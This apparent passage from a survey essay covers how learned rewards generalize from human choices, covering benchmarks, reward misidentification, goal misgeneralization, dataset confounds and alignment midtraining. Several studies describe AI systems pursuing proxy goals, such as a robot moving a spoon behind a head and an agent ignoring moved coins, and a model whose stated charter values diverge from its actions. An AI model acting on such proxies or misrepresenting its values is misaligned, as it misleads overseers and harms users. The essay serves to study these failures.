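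Choice models can also be tested when an option disappears. In *Using Disaster-Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand* (2022), Devesh Raval, Ted Rosenbaum and Nathan Wilson studied hospitals that closed suddenly because of natural disasters. They estimated standard models from patients' choices before each disaster, predicted where the closed hospital's patients would go, and compared the predictions with later admissions. Every standard model underpredicted the flow of displaced patients to the hospitals that took in the most of them.

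Suppose three hospitals have 50%, 30% and 20% of the patients in an area, and the largest closes. A logit model that treats its patients alike sends 60% of them to the second hospital and 40% to the third, in proportion to those hospitals' shares. If most of them live near the second hospital and hate traveling, the true split may be closer to 90% and 10%. Standard models include each patient's distance from each hospital, which helps, but they usually assume that everyone minds distance equally. Letting the weight on distance vary from person to person improved the predictions significantly. Some of the remaining error may have come from doctors moving their practices after the disaster.

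The forecasts did best when people faced familiar features in new combinations, as with Boston's new menus and the commuters who drove to BART. They did badly when the new option had an unmeasured property, such as whatever put people off walking to the stations. The models had a different weakness after the hospital closures, when every remaining hospital was familiar. They included the right feature but allowed for too little variation in how much people cared about it.

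### Features learned from pictures and descriptions

One way to address unmeasured properties is to stop choosing features by hand. In *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2023), Giovanni Compiani, Ilya Morozov and Stephan Seiler use pretrained neural networks to turn each product photograph and written description into a long list of numbers. Products that look alike or have similar descriptions get similar lists. The researchers then use the main dimensions of variation in these lists as the characteristics in a logit model with weights that vary from person to person.

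An experiment tested the method by recording people's first choice and what they would pick if it were unavailable. Second choices are a good test because they show which products people regard as close substitutes. Models using the learned features predicted second choices better than standard models with hand-picked attributes. In 40 product categories on Amazon, text and images also helped identify close substitutes.

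These features are available for a new product as soon as it has a photograph and a description, unlike the BLP model's term for unobserved quality. But similarity between photographs is useful only if it reflects something buyers care about. A picture of a BART station might have shown the parking lots around it, but no commuter in 1972 had made a choice that would reveal how much they minded the lots.

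The learned dimensions are also unlabeled. A model may predict that buyers of one cereal will switch to another without estimating how much they value sugar, which someone designing a sugar tax needs to know.

### When a taste changes with use

Even a correct estimate of what sugar is worth may not stay correct. If eating sugar today makes people want more of it tomorrow, the price they accept today combines two things:

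price = value of the sugar now + value of its effect on later enjoyment

Economists usually treat the whole price as the first part. Auer gives an example in which the difference matters. A person buys sugar in two periods at a price of 1 per unit. In the second period, they want 2 units plus half of what they ate in the first. They buy 2 units and then 3. Now a tax adds 0.3 to the price in the first period only.

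| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Temporary tax, fixed tastes | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Temporary tax, habit | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Both models match the immediate response, but the one with fixed tastes misses the third of the total reduction in sugar that comes after the tax has ended. At the taxed price, the person pays 1.30 for the last unit, of which 1.20 is for enjoying it now and 0.10 is for its effect on the next period. A learner that takes 1.30 as the reward for eating sugar treats value as reward, as the standard method does when it learns from clips of behavior.

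Auer's test checks whether a household's purchases fit fixed tastes for characteristics, or fit only if tastes may depend on what the household bought in the previous period. Allowing sugar and sodium to be habit-forming raised the share of cereal buyers whose purchases fit from 52.4% to 54.7%. This added 53 households, and none that fit before stopped fitting. For those 53 households, a price can't be interpreted as a measure of a fixed taste if the list of characteristics is right.

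The test doesn't identify which characteristic is responsible, because the share was almost the same whether only sugar, only sodium, or all 23 characteristics could be habit-forming. Stocking up during a sale can also make purchases look habitual.

Another 1,195 households fit the model with fixed tastes, so the simpler reading is possible for them. But with so few products per household and little change in prices, many people with real habits could also have fit that model.

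## Which level trained models take from preference data

An economist chooses a demand model's level of abstraction by listing the characteristics it includes. Nobody explicitly chooses the level for a language model, so researchers have to find it by experiment. One way is to show the language model examples in which two levels always predict the same choice, then test it on a case in which they predict different choices.

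### A value and a surface feature that always go together

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues used this design for the *Deep Value Benchmark*. In each item, a user chooses between two AI agents, each combining a deep value with a surface feature. The values include moral duties, such as justice and avoiding harm, and social values, such as tradition and security. A typical surface feature is whether the agent addresses people formally or informally. Crowdworkers rated the candidate features, and the researchers kept 20 that seemed shallow, relevant in many settings and about equally appealing in either version.

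In one item, a user repeatedly chooses between two software agents for reviewing contracts. The preferred agent always avoids harming people and adapts to its user. The rejected agent always corrects past errors and never changes its behavior. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the model must predict whether the user would pick an unchanging agent that avoids harm or an adaptive agent that corrects errors. The choice between flats N and M had the same structure.

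Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta gave about 105,000 usable answers. They picked the option with the user's apparent value 30% of the time and the option with the familiar surface feature 70%. Every model picked the option with the user's apparent value less than half the time, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Condition | Answers that followed the value |
|---|---|
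| 5 examples | 31% |
| 20 examples | 30% |
| 40 examples | 30% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25% |
| Instruction to follow the deeper value | 33% |

Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The value made more difference than model size, with rates of 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism.

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025. Nobody appears to have published results for models released in 2026, so the figures may not describe current systems.

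### What the 30% measures

The examples support both readings equally, so the benchmark measures which reading a model takes by default, and 30% is not a shortfall from a correct score of 100%. Extra examples add no information about the level of abstraction, just as repeated choices of flat A over flat B add none, which fits the nearly identical results for 5 and 40 examples.

Those results also count against the idea that the models simply misread the values. Suppose a model always recognizes the surface feature but mistakes which option has the value in one example out of ten. If it assumes that people follow their tastes nine times in ten, each misreading favors the surface feature by 9 to 1. Five examples would contain half a misreading on average, for odds of about 3 to 1. Forty would contain four, for odds of 6,561 to 1. If the models weigh evidence roughly by Bayes' rule, the rate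 of following the value should have dropped steeply between five and forty examples, but it fell by one percentage point.

The 30% rate also does not mean that the models thought the value was 30% likely to be what mattered. A model that always gave the answer it found more probable would score zero if it favored the surface feature by 51% to 49% every time. The high rate for tradition suggests that the default also varies between values.

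When the prompt explicitly tells the model to follow the deeper value, the model only has to work out which value the examples share, so a rate of 33% reflects a failure of inference rather than doubt about the level. Models did well when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models struggle to infer a value from choices. Step-by-step reasoning may have made things worse because the models' explanations often focused on surface features.

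### Would people answer differently?

Nobody seems to have given people the same test. In the benchmark's closest human check, participants were told which value the user preferred, then predicted the user's choice between two agents. They chose the agent with that value in 91% of 200 trials. This shows that people can recognize the values in the descriptions and find them a reasonable guide to choices, but the check didn't test whether people would pick out the value from confounded examples without being told.

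In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), Tamkin, Handa and colleagues showed people and models two labeled sentences and asked them to label a third. Two features of the sentences could explain the labels, such as whether they mentioned an animal and whether they mentioned an outdoor place. With no hint about which feature mattered, people were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The exception was when the intended feature was negation ("may" versus "may not"), which people got right every time.

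So people have defaults too, and some are very strong. But the task was to classify sentences, and neither feature was a value, so we can't infer from it whether people would do better than 30% on the *Deep Value Benchmark*. The experiment also suggests that training can change how a model handles ambiguity. Language models became much better at new ambiguous tasks after fine-tuning on other ambiguous tasks, but not after fine-tuning on unambiguous ones.

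### Robots that learned a stand-in

The *Deep Value Benchmark* puts its examples in the prompt, whereas reward learning uses examples to change the model's weights. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the classic study of what can go wrong in reward learning.

One study simulated three robot tasks, each with a known true reward. For each task, it used the true reward to label about 52,000 comparisons between movements, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

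| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot's true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but most movements in the data approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's position in centimeters, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Rewards of −|d| and −d both rank a spoon at 5 above a spoon at 20, but at −10 the first gives −10 and the second gives +10. The robot learned something like −d, so it tried to move the spoon behind the person's head.

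The learned reward scored the bad behavior above the good, so poor training of the robot can't explain these failures. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward, while the robot trained on the true reward scored 124. New comparisons from the same source could not reveal the stand-in.

Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. The true reward for the reaching task depended on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. It learned to reward a folded arm that spun very fast. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features, which amounts to giving the characteristics model described earlier a better list of characteristics.

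A correct reward doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the right goal either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward came from collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

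The agent still collects many moved coins by accident. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that such an agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. It carried on past the coin without seeking it out.

Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they placed the coin at random during training, instead of at the end of the level, the less often the agent pursued the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. This small amount of variation was enough because the coin was no longer always at the end wall.

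### What preference datasets reward

The confounding in these experiments was easy to find because the researchers knew the true reward. Nobody knows the true reward for chatbots, but researchers can test which features of a response predict that people will choose it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven widely used preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers.

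The method starts with the difference between the numerical representations of two responses. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such differences into a few recurring parts, describes each pair using about 4 of 32 features. A language model then names each feature from examples, and a logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being chosen when length stays the same.

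| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |

The features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model did, so a short list of features captures much of what a reward model can learn from these judgments. But people may not have wanted those features. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause people's choices.

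Hostility to environmental concerns is unlikely to explain the figure for sustainability, because three-quarters of the people who made those judgments placed themselves at the political center or left. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked, so people were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. A reward model that learned to penalize sustainability instead would fit the data just as well, but it would mark down a good answer to someone who wanted an eco-friendly holiday.

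The dislike of refusals carried over in this way on LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the site's data and tested it on safety questions. Its accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they reversed the human verdict on 1,000 comparisons in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

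A dataset also limits which levels a model can learn. If the two responses in each pair are both secular or both traditional, people's choices can't show which kind they prefer. The PRISM and Community Alignment projects gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM collected responses from 21 language models, which differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content. The way developers generate responses therefore determines much of what a model can learn from people's choices.

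### Benchmarks that contain the same shortcuts

Developers usually check reward models on benchmarks of human preferences, but a benchmark can have the same confounds as the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for such shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. In one of the benchmark's six parts, nine of the ten features that best separated chosen from rejected responses measured properties such as length and formatting. In another part, which should have been neutral, length predicted the label. In a third, on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features predicted the label. A high score on the first part is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment than a high score on the third, though a search limited to simple features can miss subtler shortcuts.

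Tests that deliberately set surface features against quality are more revealing. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model collapsed on one such test, EvalBiasBench, because it relied on superficial patterns. A model trained on a stronger language model's judgments did much better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes unstable preferences to shortcuts that predict the training labels but don't match the concept people had in mind.

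Another approach is to design test items on which a reward model can't do well by always favoring one style. Each item in *RMGAP* (2026) has four responses in different styles and twelve prompts, three calling for each style. A model that always favored the same response would be right for only three of the twelve prompts. To do better, it has to connect the style to what the user asked for.

### How similarity settles the level in advance

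These experiments show models arriving at one level or another without explaining why. Part of the answer is that a learner needs some notion of which things are alike before it can generalize at all. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, study learners in which that notion is explicit. The learner receives a table of similarities between options and keeps it fixed. From the ratings y of some options, it predicts the ratings of new ones by

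ŷ = K*ᵀK⁻¹y

K contains the similarities among the rated options, and K* contains the similarities between rated and new options. The formula gives a new option a rating close to the ratings of the options it resembles.

Take the flats again, and give A a rating of 1.1 and B a rating of −1.1, which preserves the gap of 2.2. If A and B have a similarity of zero, the formula for flat N reduces to

u(N) = 1.1 × similarity(N, A) − 1.1 × similarity(N, B)

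and likewise for M. Three learners with the same ratings but different tables then disagree about N and M:

| What makes flats alike | N's similarity to A and B | M's similarity to A and B | Chance of N over M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly parks | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 79% |
| Mostly quiet | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 21% |
| Nothing, each flat is unique | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50% |

The last row is a goods model. Each of the three learners received its table before any data on the person's choices, and that table determined the level at which the learner would generalize.

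Wynn and colleagues tested whether it helps if the similarity table matches human judgments. People rated the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions and judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers then took similarity tables from about 20 language models and gave each one to a simple learning agent. The agent chose among 25 of the actions 1,000 times, receiving roughly the human rating after each choice, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

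The more closely an agent's table agreed with people's, the better the agent chose among the new actions. Agreement correlated at 0.63 with the average morality of an agent's choices and at −0.69 with the number of immoral choices. Agreement about how new actions related to familiar ones mattered more than agreement about the familiar ones alone. In the flats example, too, the similarities in the second and third columns alone determined the result.

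The pattern held for nine of the ten qualities that people rated, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people find different things difficult. The evidence on safety during learning is weaker. Agents with more human-like tables usually earned higher average ratings while learning, but for four of the ten qualities, including morality, they also made slightly more bad choices.

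A control experiment shows how much damage the wrong kind of similarity can do. The researchers built a table that treated descriptions as alike if they had similar lengths, and compared it with the table of human judgments:

| Similarity table | What the agent had to learn | Average rating | Bad choices in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | Morality | 80.0 | 38 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 |
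| Human judgments | Text length | 70.2 | 72 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 31 |

So human-like similarity is best only for rewards that follow human distinctions. The agents are also much simpler than a modern reward model, which adjusts its representation as it learns. When Wynn and colleagues had nine language models play the same game through text, the correlation with average morality fell to 0.1. Those models made so few immoral choices that a better representation could improve little.

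A study of larger models suggests that similarities in their internal activity still shape how training spreads. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their behavior on 65 others. They then tried to predict the changes from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the values predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45, where the maximum for any measure of this kind was about 0.89.

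Values that seem similar to people may therefore be only distantly related in the model, and values that seem unrelated may be closely linked. The researchers cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer would have had little reason to expect this from the names of the values alone.

### Setting the default before the choices arrive

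If a model's existing associations determine how it interprets ambiguous choices, changing those associations should change the interpretation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences were consistent with a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or only a liking for those particular cheeses.

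Two copies of a model were trained on the same choices. Before this training, one copy had read documents that explained the choices by affordability, and the other had read documents that explained them by pro-American values. After it, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the choices were identical, the difference came from the documents.

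Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such a default is easy to change. They trained models to assign ships to trade routes, first on documents about dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or maximized profit, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and models trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

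The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favored the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. Baines and colleagues call the effect of the documents brittle, which is fair if the 164 examples are mistakes. But the other 8,028 examples did not indicate which motive mattered, and all the informative ones favored the opposite motive. A Bayesian learner that began with 9 to 1 odds in favor of the charter would also have come to favor profit.

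Conversation with the models did not reveal the change. The charter model that now mostly chose profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A model's stated values may not match its behavior, so a developer who wants to know which level it has learned needs to test it on choices where the levels lead to different answers.

The type of later training also matters. With a different model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when the model then learned from worked examples, but by only 8% when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar limit. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason.

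## What people can tell a learner beyond their choices

When a person's choices fit several explanations equally well, a learner can ask which features they liked, why they chose as they did, or which of two well-chosen options they would prefer. If flat A is both quieter and closer to a park than flat B, one such answer can show whether the person likes parks or quiet, which any number of further choices of A over B can't do.

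### Asking which features mattered

Suppose the person who picked flat A adds that they picked it for the quiet. Because they didn't mention the park, most listeners would infer that it mattered little. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turns this inference into an algorithm. The learner keeps the person's choice but swaps the two options' values on the features the person didn't mention. It then trains on both the original comparison and the new ones.

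With the flats, there is only one swap to make. If A loses its park, it has the same features as flat M, and if B gains one, it has the same features as flat N. The learner therefore adds a preference for M over N, which is exactly the comparison that the record lacked. If it expects both preferences to hold nine times in ten, then

p + q = ln 9 and q − p = ln 9

so quiet is worth 2.2 and parks are worth nothing. The more features the person leaves unmentioned, the more data the learner gains. Five unmentioned features yield up to 31 extra comparisons, one for each combination of swaps.

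The learner can infer too much from an explanation, because people often give only their main reason. Someone who values quiet at 1.7 and parks at 0.5 would choose M over N 77% of the time, but the learner would predict 90%. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only values that appeared in the comparison. This assumes that the unmentioned features didn't affect that choice, but they could still affect others.

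The full method also asks about each feature separately. In the mushroom-foraging game used to test it, for example, it asks whether the person prefers the color of one mushroom or the other. The mushrooms had six features, such as color, smell and weight, and the true reward depended on one, three or all six. In simulations with perfectly truthful answers, the full method learned an accurate reward from the fewest comparisons, and a learner that saw only choices between whole mushrooms did worst. The full method's advantage was greatest when few features mattered.

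A study with 36 people showed the same pattern. Answering a question about every feature took longer and was more frustrating than only choosing a mushroom. People who also described their reasons did not report significantly more frustration, but with 12 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

However, the researchers taught the participants to apply a formula for tastiness, so they knew exactly which features mattered and did not have to work out their own tastes. The study shows that people can communicate reasons they already know, which is easier than discovering why they prefer one flat to another.

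Peng and colleagues also point out that some preferences may not break down into features. A person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size, and may give a meaningless answer if asked about bounciness.

### Correcting the learner in words

Peng and colleagues supplied the list of features themselves, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model find the features. Given pairs of options, such as two movies, the model writes reasons for choosing each one. It groups these reasons into themes and condenses the themes into a short list of named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humor. It then judges which movie in a pair ranks higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the judgments into scores. A regression is fitted to predict each score from the 4,096 numbers that represent a movie. The learner then has to estimate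 only ten weights per person, each with a name the person can understand.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran one experiment with 450 people on moral dilemmas and another with 449 people on movies. Each person made 20 choices. Some people only chose. Others also saw three inferences the learner had made about them after each choice, such as that they love emotional movies. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-step scale.

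The learner uses these corrections as a starting point for the weights. In a simplified version with the flats, suppose the person says that they are indifferent to parks and love quiet, and the learner scores these statements as 0 and 2. Instead of looking for the smallest weights that fit the choices, it looks for the weights closest to the statements. It minimizes

p² + (q − 2)² subject to p + q = ln 9

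which gives about 0.1 for parks and 2.1 for quiet. The predicted chance of choosing M over N is then 88%, compared with 50% without the statements.

The table gives the change in accuracy on choices that the learner hadn't seen, in percentage points:

| Change to the learner | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Named dimensions, plus keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 more | −0.7 (no clear effect) |
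| Named dimensions, plus changing inferences on a scale | +2.3 more | +2.6 more |

The gains in the top row came from choosing better dimensions and required no extra answers from the participants. Naming the dimensions may not have been necessary. When Wojtowicz and colleagues used the ten dimensions along which the options varied most, without naming them, accuracy was about as good for movies and somewhat lower for moral dilemmas.

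The other two rows show the effect of adding people's corrections. Corrections helped most when the learner had only a few choices to learn from, and their advantage shrank as the number of choices grew. This suggests that corrections are most useful when an assistant has just started learning about someone.

However, people can correct only the inferences they see. The named dimensions captured about 15% of the variation among movies and among moral dilemmas, and 15 such dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among chatbot responses. Someone who chose flat A for its morning light could delete a mistaken inference about parks, but could not add light to the list.

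### Why N against M is the question to ask

A learner can also ask for another choice and select the options itself. A standard way is to pick the question that would reduce the learner's uncertainty most on average, measured in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely explanations of a person's choices, such as a taste for parks and a taste for quiet.

| Question | Chance of the first flat if parks matter | Chance of the first flat if quiet matters | Expected information |
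|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| N or B? | 90% | 50% | 0.15 bits |
| M or B? | 50% | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| N or M? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The best question is whether the person prefers N or M, because the quiet and parks readings predict opposite answers. If the person chooses M once, the quiet reading becomes nine times as likely as the parks reading. But this question can't distinguish a taste for quiet streets from a wish to sleep, since both favor M. To distinguish those, the learner could offer a choice between flat S, which has soundproof windows on a noisy street, and the flat on a quiet street below the drummer. The learner can construct such a question only if it has already thought of both readings.

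*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this method to robots that have already watched a person perform a task. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. A standard learner treats that oversight as evidence about what the person wants, then uses its first questions to correct the mistake.

Merker and colleagues instead sort the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. They use the variation in the demonstrations to find the neglected features and a language model to find the irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of its uncertainty then concerns the neglected features,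 so the most informative questions are about them. In simulations, this approach improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, the sorting and this explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and the two together worked better than either alone. The researchers supplied the correct sorting and told participants the goals of the task, so the study did not test what happens when the robot misjudges which features the person neglected.

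Directing people's attention to one feature has a drawback because it can change what they choose. Someone who values parks at 1.7 and quiet at 0.5 would choose N over M 77% of the time, but would choose M 62% of the time if the learner asked them to consider only quiet. Merker and colleagues account for this by treating the answer as evidence about quiet alone, but the learner then learns nothing about how quiet compares with parks. In their simulations with one neglected feature, questions with explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

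The instructions people receive also affect how a learner should interpret their choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips of a vehicle collecting rewards on its way to a goal. People can judge a clip by the rewards it contains or by how good the vehicle's decisions were. Training people to use either rule made their answers conform closely to it, while rewording the question had weaker effects.

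This training could help with the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues describe, because the standard method assumes that people count only the rewards in the clip. But the training may be hard to reuse across tasks. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had participants learn a rule and then apply it to a new task, the training failed for one of the rules, perhaps because it had tired people out.

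### Asking why

These methods can move the learner from characteristics to ends only if the ends are already on its list. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose finding the ends by asking why each objective matters, then asking the same about the answer. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic and construction saves time, while avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes saves money. The questions stop when the remaining objectives satisfactorily cover the task, so a person has to judge when to stop.

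The designer then finds something measurable for each end, such as the length of the trip in seconds. If the list is too long or too hard to measure, the framework allows the designer to replace an outcome with its causes. This can discard what the designer learned by asking why. Suppose the designer knows that the person wants sleep, but sleep is hard to measure and the only cause of it on the designer's diagram is a quiet street. Under the framework, the designer could then reward quiet streets instead, which gives no credit to flat S. The substitution is safe only if the diagram includes every important cause of sleep.

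Finally, the person compares imaginary outcomes, and each answer rules out about half of the remaining combinations of weights. This takes few questions if every answer is right, but one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights. Someone who answers correctly nine times in ten has a 35% chance of answering ten questions without a mistake. Shi and Knox offer the framework as theory and have not tested it with people.

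### From a paintbrush to art supplies

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to generalize from particular objects to a category. In its example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The language model compares the demonstration with movements the person did not prefer and describes the person's intention as packing art supplies. When the robot later encounters molding clay, the language model classifies the clay as serving the same intention, so the robot applies the reward it learned for the paintbrush. The robot does not apply that reward to a toothbrush, although a toothbrush is closer to a paintbrush in name and shape.

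This method was tested on four tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, measuring how often the robot correctly predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. It did about 20% better than the next best method at packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% better at placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods included matching objects by appearance, matching them by the wording of their descriptions, and asking the language model to match them without first stating an intention.

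But in every task, the correct intention concerned a category, such as art supplies or valuables. No test included a person who wanted one particular paintbrush, so the tests can't show whether the method would generalize too far. A single paintbrush also fits the narrower intention of packing painting supplies, which would exclude the clay. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models may vary unpredictably in how abstract an intention they infer, and that their system doesn't yet detect when its inferences are uncertain.

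The intention is the language model's guess, so relying on it without further evidence is another form of default generalization. But because the guess is written as a sentence, the robot could show it to the person and ask whether it is too broad or too narrow.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Asking people for their reasons is useful only if their answers are related to why they choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people cited differences that did not exist.

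Because people didn't mention position, the algorithm of Peng and colleagues would treat it as irrelevant. That would be wrong for predicting what people will pick from a table, but it is probably right about what they want from stockings, since few people would want an assistant to buy whatever is on the right. So a stated reason can be a poor account of what caused a choice and still be a reasonable guide to what the person values.

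Choice-blindness experiments also raise doubts about people's explanations of their choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People pointed out only 13% of the switches and often gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of judgments that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the rejected response as their choice. They objected to only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that said the name "morning star" came from the planet Venus. When the page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Other explanations drew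 on the response the person had originally chosen, or were too vague to trace to either response.

However, people who say nothing may still have noticed. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs it had affected, the total rose to 92%. Participants' pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Of the ten people who never objected before the reveal, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted to giving reasons for a picture they had not chosen.

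People may also go along with a choice they did not make without adopting it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated faces and then explained some of their ratings, a few of which the researchers had altered by three points. They missed about 41% of the alterations, but when they later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of cases. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that other studies have found short-lived shifts toward the option that was swapped in for the one people chose.

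For reward learning, it makes little difference whether people miss a swap or notice it and politely say nothing, because the learner receives an invented reason in both cases. But the experiments asked people to explain choices they had not made, so they don't show that people are usually wrong about the choices they did make. In Wu's study, people also had to explain an unfamiliar text with the alternative no longer in view. When people give reasons to a learner, both options can at least stay on the screen.

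The experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because the participants were choosing according to their own tastes. Their corrections improved predictions of other choices in three of the four comparisons, which should not have happened if people had simply made them up. In the fourth, keeping or removing inferences about movies did not improve accuracy, yet people clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes. So a person's approval of a learner's description is not enough to show that the description is right.

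### How much weight to give a reason

A learner can treat a stated reason as uncertain evidence. Suppose 80% of people who care about quiet would give quiet as their reason for choosing flat A, and so would 20% of people who care about parks. Hearing "quiet" then favors the hypothesis that the person cares about quiet by 4 to 1. This is weaker evidence than a choice of M over N, which favors that hypothesis by 9 to 1, but much stronger than another choice of A over B, which doesn't help distinguish the two motives. If people say "quiet" only because it sounds sensible, they will say it equally often whatever they care about, and even repeated answers won't help the learner.

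A developer can estimate these percentages by asking people for their reasons and then offering them N and M. If most people who say "quiet" choose M and most who say "parks" choose N, their reasons are informative. The check is also practical for an individual user, since it takes only one or two more choices.

Even an unreliable reason can be useful if it names something the learner had not considered. If neither parks nor quiet explains a person's choices well, the person may say that they chose flat A for its morning light. The learner can test this reason without believing it by adding light to its list, finding two flats that differ mainly in their light, and asking which one the person would rather see.

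## What a wrong level costs when the reward is optimized

A learned reward can predict people's choices well and still be a poor guide to action. The predictions concern choices among the options people actually face, but a system that acts on the reward searches for whatever scores highest, including options unlike any in the recorded choices.

Suppose the true utilities of flats run from 0 to 2.2, and a reward scores 99% of flats correctly but overrates the other 1% by 3 units. If we compare two flats at random, there is only about a 2% chance that either is overrated. But an assistant that chooses the highest-scoring of 1,000 flats will almost certainly pick an overrated one, because even one such flat would outscore all the accurately rated ones. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue that training a chatbot against a preference model can likewise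 amplify the model's errors instead of averaging over them.

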